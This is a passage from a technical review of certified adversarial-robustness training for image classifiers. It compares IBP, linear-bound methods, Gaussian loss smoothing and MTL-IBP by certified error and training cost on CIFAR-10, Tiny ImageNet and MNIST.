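On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs: one on unperturbed images, 80 with rising ε and 79 at the full ε. On Tiny ImageNet they trained for 80 epochs, with ε rising for 10 or 20. The table compares their certified errors with those from the long schedule of Xu and colleagues:

| Dataset and network | IBP+backward, long schedule | IBP+backward, short schedule | IBP, short schedule | IBP with all changes, short schedule |
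|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer CNN | 66.62% | 69.67% | 67.01% | 65.58% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 67.77% | 70.07% | 67.45% | 65.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 68.25% | 71.26% | 68.28% | 66.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer CNN | 87.31% | 82.81% | 82.84% | 82.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 84.14% | 83.08% | 83.00% | 82.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt | 86.95% | 86.43% | 87.10% | 85.77% |

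All networks in the last three columns have batch normalisation after every layer. Their CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three or five runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points, and the Tiny ImageNet figures are from the better of two schedules. The best single run on CIFAR-10 reached 65.03%, again with the plain CNN.

With all the changes, IBP had a lower certified error on every network than IBP+backward had reached on the long schedule. Some of this improvement is unrelated to the bounds. For the plain CNN on Tiny ImageNet, even IBP+backward improved by 4.5 points between the two studies, although it trained for a tenth as many epochs. Shi and colleagues used the full 64 × 64 images, which Xu and colleagues had cropped to 56 × 56. The extra batch normalisation also helped. The wide residual network no longer outperformed the plain CNN, but the version in the second study was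 five times smaller.

An ablation on the 7-layer CNN shows how much each change contributes on CIFAR-10. Without batch normalisation, IBP had a certified error of 69.43%. Adding batch normalisation after the convolutions alone made little difference (69.21%), but also adding it after the hidden fully connected layer reduced the error to 67.01%. Adding the two loss terms lowered it to 66.34%, and then adding the new initialisation lowered it to 65.58%. Without the loss terms, the new initialisation slightly raised the error, from 67.01% to 67.63%.

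Shi and colleagues also applied their changes to IBP+backward. Batch normalisation helped, but the new initialisation and the extra loss terms made no significant difference. The researchers suggest this is because the linear bounds already keep the output bounds tighter and more neurons active. If so, the linear bounds solve much the same problem as the initialisation and loss terms, and combining them brings little benefit.

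Linear bounds can also help at the full ε if it is small. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Shi and colleagues report a certified error of 47.15% for their IBP method and 48.28% for IBP+backward with the usual switch to IBP. Keeping the linear bounds until the end lowered the error to 43.61% without loss fusion but raised it to 60.44% with fusion. The fused bound is fast enough for large networks, but here it was a poor replacement for separate bounds on the margins.

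### Cost per step and cost per training run

Linear bounds slow training only during the epochs in which ε is rising. Based on the epoch times Xu and colleagues report, their 2,000-epoch run with the 7-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 works out to about 14.5 hours on four GPUs. The same schedule with IBP alone would have taken about 12 hours, so the linear bounds added 21% to the training time.

The number of epochs matters much more. Shi and colleagues compared total training times on CIFAR-10, for slightly different versions of the 7-layer CNN:

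| Method | Epochs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, long schedule | 3,200 | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | 3,200 | 101 |
| IBP+backward with loss fusion, long schedule | 2,000 | 58 |
| IBP, short schedule | 160 | 2.4 |
| IBP+backward with loss fusion, short schedule | 160 | 3.0 |
| IBP with all changes, short schedule | 160 | 2.6 |

The improved IBP method used 22 times fewer GPU-hours than fused IBP+backward did on the long schedule. Shorter training accounts for a factor of 12.5. The rest comes mainly from hardware, since the long run used four older GPUs and the short run used one newer GPU.

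The absolute time savings are larger for residual networks. Based on the epoch times of Xu and colleagues, training the wide residual network on Tiny ImageNet would take about 108 hours on four GPUs. Shi and colleagues trained their smaller version in about 9 hours on one GPU.

Loss fusion therefore removed most of the extra computation per step, but by itself it did not make certified training fast. It also appears to work well only with a long schedule. On CIFAR-10, cutting training from 2,000 epochs to 160 raised the certified error of fused IBP+backward by 2.3 to 3.0 points, even though the networks in the short runs had more batch normalisation.

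### Certified errors reported in 2025 and 2026

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main certified training methods with a common implementation and systematic tuning. Every network in their main comparison is the plain 7-layer CNN, with batch normalisation. The lowest certified errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet came from MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of an IBP loss and an adversarial loss:

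| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, with the changes of Shi and colleagues | 44.01% | 64.72% | 80.18% |
| IBP+backward with loss fusion | 42.89% | 67.41% | 77.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 35.59% | 64.59% | 72.27% |

MTL-IBP was also best at 2/255. At 8/255, the paper that introduced it had reported a nearly identical 64.56%.

Progress since 2021 has been uneven. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified error is less than half a point below the best run of Shi and colleagues, while on Tiny ImageNet it fell by ten points. Mao and colleagues certified their networks with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, while the earlier studies used IBP, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The verifier probably explains only a small part of the drop on Tiny ImageNet, because plain IBP training improved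 by just two points with the new verifier and better tuning combined.

Linear bounds helped in two of the three settings, both with a small ε. Fused IBP+backward beat IBP by 2.3 points on Tiny ImageNet and by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, but it was 2.7 points worse than IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that the error of IBP grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is one reason for using a fairly shallow network. They also cite work that recommends wider networks over deeper ones. Their main results do not include residual networks, DenseNets or 64×64 ImageNet, so they do not show how the newer losses would perform there.

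Low certified error also comes with high clean error. The MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 misclassifies 45.7% of unperturbed images, compared with 8.7% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods over a range of trade-offs between the two errors in their 2026 study. By automatically tuning MTL-IBP and SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example, they improved on earlier results at 2/255. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates. They also conclude that recent progress is smaller than earlier papers claimed, especially for large perturbations.

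## Whether tighter bounds train better networks

Researchers who reduce the computation needed for linear bounds assume that tighter bounds are worth having. They usually are when certifying a trained network, but their value for training is less clear. Several papers since 2018 had reported that IBP, the loosest common method, often trained networks with lower certified error than tighter methods did. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured this paradox on several datasets and looked for its causes.

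### Five kinds of bounds on the same networks

The study compared IBP with four tighter methods:

- hBox, a simple hybrid zonotope that treats unstable ReLUs as IBP does but handles everything else exactly
- IBP+backward, with the linear bounds kept until the end of training
- full backward bounds with equal slopes
- CROWN

The networks were small: a five-layer fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network, and a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the same bounds they used to train it.

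The table gives the certified errors at ε = 0.3 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for the others. "Tightness" is again the area under the curve of certified accuracy, here for an MNIST network with ordinary training:

| Bounds | Tightness | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
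| IBP | 0.73 | 26.0% | 13.2% | 59.6% | 48.0% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 43.0% | 16.3% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| IBP+backward | 2.15 | 29.5% | 24.6% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Equal slopes | 3.00 | 35.8% | 30.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 42.7% | 29.8% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 76.6% | out of memory |

IBP had the lowest error in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, IBP+backward was ahead by 0.7 points, less than the 1.8-point standard deviation across IBP runs with different random seeds. Some of IBP's leads are uncertain too. Its 26.0% on the first MNIST network was the best of ten runs, and the average was 29.3%, about the same as IBP+backward's single run. IBP's lead is much clearer on the convolutional MNIST network, where it averaged 13.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

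IBP training still gave lower certified error when other bounds were used for certification, so its advantage was not only due to certifying each network with its own training bounds. For the convolutional MNIST network trained with full backward bounds, the lowest certified error from any of the five methods was 26.0%, about twice the error of the IBP network.

The size of the perturbation matters more. At ε = 0.1, the certified error of the fully connected MNIST network was 7.5% with equal slopes, 8.4% with CROWN, 9.4% with IBP+backward and 10.5% with IBP. For the convolutional network, it was 5.1% with equal slopes and 5.4% with IBP. The paradox therefore appears mostly at large perturbations.

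Fading out the linear bounds during training, as the usual CROWN-IBP schedule does, also avoided most of the harm. At ε = 0.3 this gave 22.1% on the fully connected network and 13.4% on the convolutional one.

### Why tighter bounds should help

In every column of the table, hBox had a higher error than IBP, even though its bounds are never looser. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method is never looser than a second, its lowest achievable certified error is no higher. This is because the first method certifies at least as many images with the second method's best weights, and its own best weights do at least as well. Among their five methods, the theorem applies to hBox and IBP, and it suggests that hBox should have done at least as well as IBP.

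Tighter bounds also allow exact analysis of more functions. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [−t, t], the upper lines are (x + t)/2 and (t − x)/2, which add up to t, the true maximum. With lower slopes of 0, the lower bound is 0, which is also exact. IBP gives an upper bound of 2t because it allows both ReLUs to reach t at once.

No other ReLU network for |x| would solve this problem for IBP. The IBP upper bound of a sum is the sum of its terms' upper bounds. For it to be exact, every term must reach its own IBP bound at both x = t and x = −t, where |x| is largest. The same condition then holds for the inputs of every active neuron whose value changes with t. In the first layer, this would require a function ax + b that changes with x but has the same value at t and −t, which is impossible.

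This rules out exact bounds but not good approximations. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certified with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training will find them or that they will be small.

Both arguments assume that training finds the best weights. Jovanović and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the loss, and identified two properties, discontinuity and sensitivity, that make it harder for gradient descent to minimise.

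### Bounds that jump

Suppose a network has one input x in [−1, 1], one trainable weight w, and the output

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1.

The ReLU's input ranges over [w − 1, w + 1]. When w is just below zero, the negative side of this range is longer, so CROWN's area rule picks the lower slope 0 and the lower bound on y is 1. When w is just above zero, the rule picks slope 1 and the bound becomes w. As w crosses zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0:

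| w | True minimum and IBP | CROWN | Equal slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient does not reflect the drop. It is 0 just below zero and 1 just above, so gradient ascent on the bound would increase w further instead of moving it back to the better side. IBP+backward has the same problem because its final pass uses the same rule.

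hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) and the output is their difference, the true output is always zero. While the neurons are unstable, hBox gives a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become the identity, their inputs cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP and equal-slope bounds have no jumps, because each of their rules changes continuously as a neuron becomes stable.

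Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of jumps separately from that of tightness. They trained the convolutional MNIST network with IBP bounds that they loosened by up to a fixed amount before every ReLU. In one version, they always added the full amount. In the others, the amount jumped up and down as the weights changed, but the bounds were never looser than in the first version. With a maximum of 1, the version without jumps gave a certified error of 20.0%. A version with few jumps did slightly better, at 18.2%, but one with very many jumps averaged 43.0% over four runs. With a maximum of 0.01, the jumps did no harm. So jumps can ruin training even when the bounds are tighter, but only if the jumps are large and frequent.

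### Bounds that curve

Equal slopes avoid the jump, but the last column of the table has a valley. The slope of both lines is (1 + w)/2, which multiplies the lowest input, w − 1, and gives the lower bound

1 + (1 + w)(w − 1)/2 = (1 + w²)/2.

The true minimum is constant over this range, so the relaxation alone creates the valley. If w starts just below zero, gradient ascent lowers it to −1, where the neuron dies and the bound stays at 1. If w starts just above zero, it rises to 1, and the bound can keep increasing from there.

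The curve is more complicated in deeper networks because the slopes of later ReLUs depend on bounds that contain the slopes of earlier ones. To measure this, Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by a multiple δ of the gradient. They write the output bounds as a ratio of two polynomials in δ and call the highest possible degree the sensitivity.

IBP and hBox have a sensitivity (degree) of 1, so their bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With M neurons per layer, CROWN and equal slopes have a degree of up to 2M after the second affine layer, and each further pair of ReLU and affine layers multiplies it by up to 3M. For five affine layers with 400 neurons each, the limit is 54 × 400⁴, or about 1.4 trillion. The limit for IBP+backward is smaller but still grows as a power of M. These are worst-case limits, and the actual curves may be much simpler.

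Together, the two properties fit the results in the main table, since every tighter method has at least one and IBP has neither. They explain the results at small perturbations less well. Equal slopes beat IBP at ε = 0.1, even though their worst-case degree is the same there. Smaller perturbations leave fewer neurons unstable, which may make the curves easier to follow than expected from the degree.

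Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair existing relaxations, but none of their modifications beat IBP. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the switch between slopes but creates a new jump when a neuron dies. Using the same line for dead neurons removes that jump but makes the bounds much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN.

### Smoothing the loss instead of the bounds

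Balauca and colleagues leave the relaxation as it is and smooth the loss. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss L(θ) at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)],

where every entry of e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average has no jumps, and they prove that it is differentiable everywhere if the loss does not grow too fast. It also makes narrow local minima shallower. A very small σ changes little, while a large one flattens the loss until it no longer guides training.

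In the one-neuron network, for example, CROWN's lower bound has a slope of 1 at w = 0.1, so gradient ascent increases w, although the bound is much higher on the other side of zero. After smoothing with σ = 0.1, the slope at the same point is about −1.6, so gradient ascent moves w back across the jump.

The exact average would require infinitely many evaluations, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. The gradient-free one (PGPE) draws random changes e and computes the loss at θ + e and θ − e. It then multiplies each e by the difference between the two losses and adds up the results. Because it compares losses, it can detect a jump. It also works with bounds that a program cannot differentiate. But it used 256 loss evaluations per step, so each step explored only 128 directions in networks with thousands of weights.

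The gradient-based approximation, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at randomly changed weights. Two samples per step were enough, so it only doubles the computation. However, gradients do not account for jumps in the loss. In the one-neuron example, RGS would give an average slope of 0.84 at w = 0.1, which still points the wrong way. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous.

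### Results of training with DeepPoly

The table gives the certified errors for two architectures, with three and five layers. Balauca and colleagues certified all the networks with MN-BaB, so the differences come from training. They did not report every combination:

| Network and setting | Parameters | IBP | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with PGPE | DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
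| 3 layers, MNIST, 0.1 | 5,200 | 8.77% | – | 9.96% | 8.47% | 8.12% |
| 3 layers, MNIST, 0.3 | 5,200 | 22.77% | – | 33.31% | 25.72% | – |
| 3 layers, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6,800 | 62.31% | – | 63.28% | 61.05% | 58.86% |
| 3 layers, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6,800 | 74.28% | – | 77.03% | 77.81% | – |
| 5 layers, MNIST, 0.1 | 166,000 | 4.18% | 3.75% | 4.05% | – | 2.85% |
| 5 layers, MNIST, 0.3 | 166,000 | 12.29% | 11.32% | – | – | 12.96% |
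| 5 layers, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 54.64% | 46.19% | 46.84% | – | 45.09% |
| 5 layers, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 281,000 | 70.88% | 70.38% | – | – | 74.75% |
| 5 layers, Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.17 million | 86.08% | 81.93% | – | – | 80.27% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beat IBP in every comparison at small perturbations and lost in every one at large perturbations. At large ε, starting from IBP-trained weights lowered the error of the five-layer network with RGS to 11.31% on MNIST, about the same as MTL-IBP, and to 70.75% on CIFAR-10, about the same as IBP. Balauca and colleagues suggest that a large ε leaves many neurons unstable, and that networks then need IBP's stronger regularization of their weights to be certifiable.

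On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, DeepPoly without smoothing was 7.8 points better than IBP, and RGS added only 1.8 points. So in this setting ordinary gradient descent benefited from tighter bounds despite the difficult loss surface. The success of RGS, which cannot detect jumps, also suggests that jumps are not the main obstacle for these networks, although PGPE is separately limited by exploring few directions.

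PGPE also made it possible to train with bounds that optimise the lower slopes. On an MNIST network with 1,100 parameters, these bounds lowered the certified error only slightly, from 15.00% with DeepPoly to 14.85%, and took about twice as much computation.

### The computation behind these results

Based on the reported time per epoch, training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with DeepPoly and RGS took about 350 GPU-hours. IBP took one hour on the same type of GPU, and MTL-IBP took just over three. Smoothing only doubles the time, so almost all of the difference comes from computing full backward bounds. PGPE took about 840 GPU-hours for the three-layer network with 6,800 parameters, and some of its runs lasted more than a week on eight GPUs.

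A larger network trained with a method that needs less computation can still do better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where lower percentages are better, a wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters reached 40.66% with DeepPoly and RGS and 43.64% with MTL-IBP. But in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the usual 7-layer network, which has 17 million parameters, reached 35.59% with MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues could not train that network with DeepPoly because it would have taken too much computation.

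### Attacks during training, tight bounds afterwards

MTL-IBP avoids tight bounds during training altogether. It comes from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, which combines an attack with IBP. The attack underestimates the worst loss and IBP overestimates it, so a weighted average can fall anywhere between the two. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the MTL-IBP loss is

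(1 − λ) × (loss at the attacked image) + λ × (IBP loss).

CC-IBP averages the margins first and then computes a single loss from

(1 − λ) × (margin at the attacked image) + λ × (IBP lower bound on the margin).

For example, suppose there are two classes, the attack lowers the margin to 1, the IBP lower bound on the margin is −3, and the true minimum is 0.5. The losses are then 0.31 for the attack, 3.05 for IBP and 0.47 for the true worst case. With λ = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.59 and the CC-IBP loss is 0.44. The CC-IBP loss is below the true worst case here, and MTL-IBP doesn't guarantee an upper bound either. Like the random projections of Wong and colleagues, both methods train on a loss that may underestimate the worst case and leave the guarantee to a verifier.

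De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if one parameter moves the loss continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss without ever decreasing it. They argue that this range matters more than the exact formula. SABR also meets the definition. The setting that came closest to the true worst-case loss was not always the best, which is further evidence against treating tightness as the goal of training.

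The best weight λ depends strongly on ε. In the first version of their paper, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 near λ = 0.5 at ε = 8/255, but between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255. At the smaller ε, IBP pushes training only slightly towards networks that are easier to verify.

The attack adds little to the training time because one gradient step is usually enough. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP training took 10,800 seconds with the one-step attack, 15% longer than the 9,400 seconds it took with the clean image instead. An eight-step attack raised the time to 17,700 seconds and lowered the certified error only from 37.1% to 36.2%. Leaving out the attack raised the error to 61.2%.

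The verifier then supplies the tight bounds. The first version of the paper gives these certified errors for the same MTL-IBP networks under three verifiers:

| Setting | IBP | Better of IBP and CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 100% | 48.65% | 36.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.36% | 65.36% | 64.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 85.74% | 77.29% | 75.86% |
| 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 | 98.59% | 89.13% | 87.87% |

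At 2/255, IBP certifies no images, although it was part of the training loss. CROWN certifies about half of the test set, and branch and bound almost two thirds. At 8/255, tighter verification adds less than a percentage point.

On 64×64 ImageNet, the plain 7-layer network had a clean error of 79.85% and a certified error of 87.87%, compared with a certified error of 91.27% for the older wide residual network that Xu and colleagues trained with fused IBP+backward. The plain network had the lower certified error even when only CROWN and IBP were used to certify it, so branch and bound does not explain the improvement. The plain network took about 98 hours to train. On Tiny ImageNet, later tuning by De Palma and colleagues lowered the certified error from 75.86% to 73.91%.

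### What remained after equal tuning

Comparisons between papers can exaggerate such gains because researchers usually tune a new method more carefully than older ones. Mao and colleagues avoided this in CTBENCH by tuning all methods alike. They also corrected errors in how earlier code computed batch normalisation, such as using statistics from only part of a batch.

IBP's certified error fell in all five settings, so part of the published advantage of newer methods disappeared. The table shows how far MTL-IBP was ahead of IBP in certified error, in percentage points:

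| Setting | Published results | Equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

At 8/255, MTL-IBP's remaining advantage in certified error is negligible, which fits the conclusion of Kaulen and colleagues about large perturbations, but it lowered the clean error from 51.5% to 45.7%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, it kept most of its lead in certified error. The case for linear bounds is weaker. Fused IBP+backward beat IBP by one to two points in those two settings, but the two methods were within 0.1 points on MNIST.

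CTBENCH also shows how many more images a better verifier could certify. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network resisted attacks on 67.7% of the test images and MN-BaB certified 64.4%, so an exact verifier could add at most 3.3 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, the limit is below one point. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on 72.4% of the images at 2/255, but the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in training networks that are both robust and verifiable.

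### Changing the architecture

Another approach, Lipschitz-based training, limits how far the scores can move for a given change in the input, usually measured in the ℓ2 norm, and needs neither intervals nor linear relaxations. If the branch F of a residual block can stretch distances by a factor of at most c, the simple limit for x + F(x) is 1 + c, which can be loose because it ignores any cancellation between the branch and the skip connection. LiResNet, a residual network designed for this training, keeps activations out of the branch, so each block is a single linear map x + Wx. If W multiplies its input by −0.5, the limit falls from 1.5 to the exact value of 0.5. Results for the ℓ2 norm are not directly comparable with those in the tables here. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball would need a radius of 0.43 to cover the ℓ∞ box at 2/255.

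There are also architectures designed specifically for the ℓ∞ norm. De Palma and colleagues list one of them, SortNet, with a certified error of 59.61% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five points lower than MTL-IBP's. At 2/255, SortNet's certified error was 43.06%, more than six points higher than MTL-IBP's.

### Where a cheaper tight bound would help

Tighter bounds are most likely to help when perturbations are small. DeepPoly clearly beat IBP on the 5-layer networks in this range, but it has required too much computation to train the 7-layer network. A method that produced similar bounds in a few plain passes could be tested on that network, where it would have to beat MTL-IBP as well as IBP.

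Such a method would also be useful where the network has to stay small. Balauca and colleagues mention aircraft control and embedded medical devices, where designers cannot make up for loose bounds with a larger network. The method would help verification too, especially when the verifier uses branch and bound.

Reducing the computation needed for tight bounds would not be enough to improve training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. DeepPoly did worse than IBP, with or without smoothing, even on networks small enough to train with DeepPoly. A new bound would also have to make the loss easier to optimise, or push neurons to be stable as strongly as IBP does.
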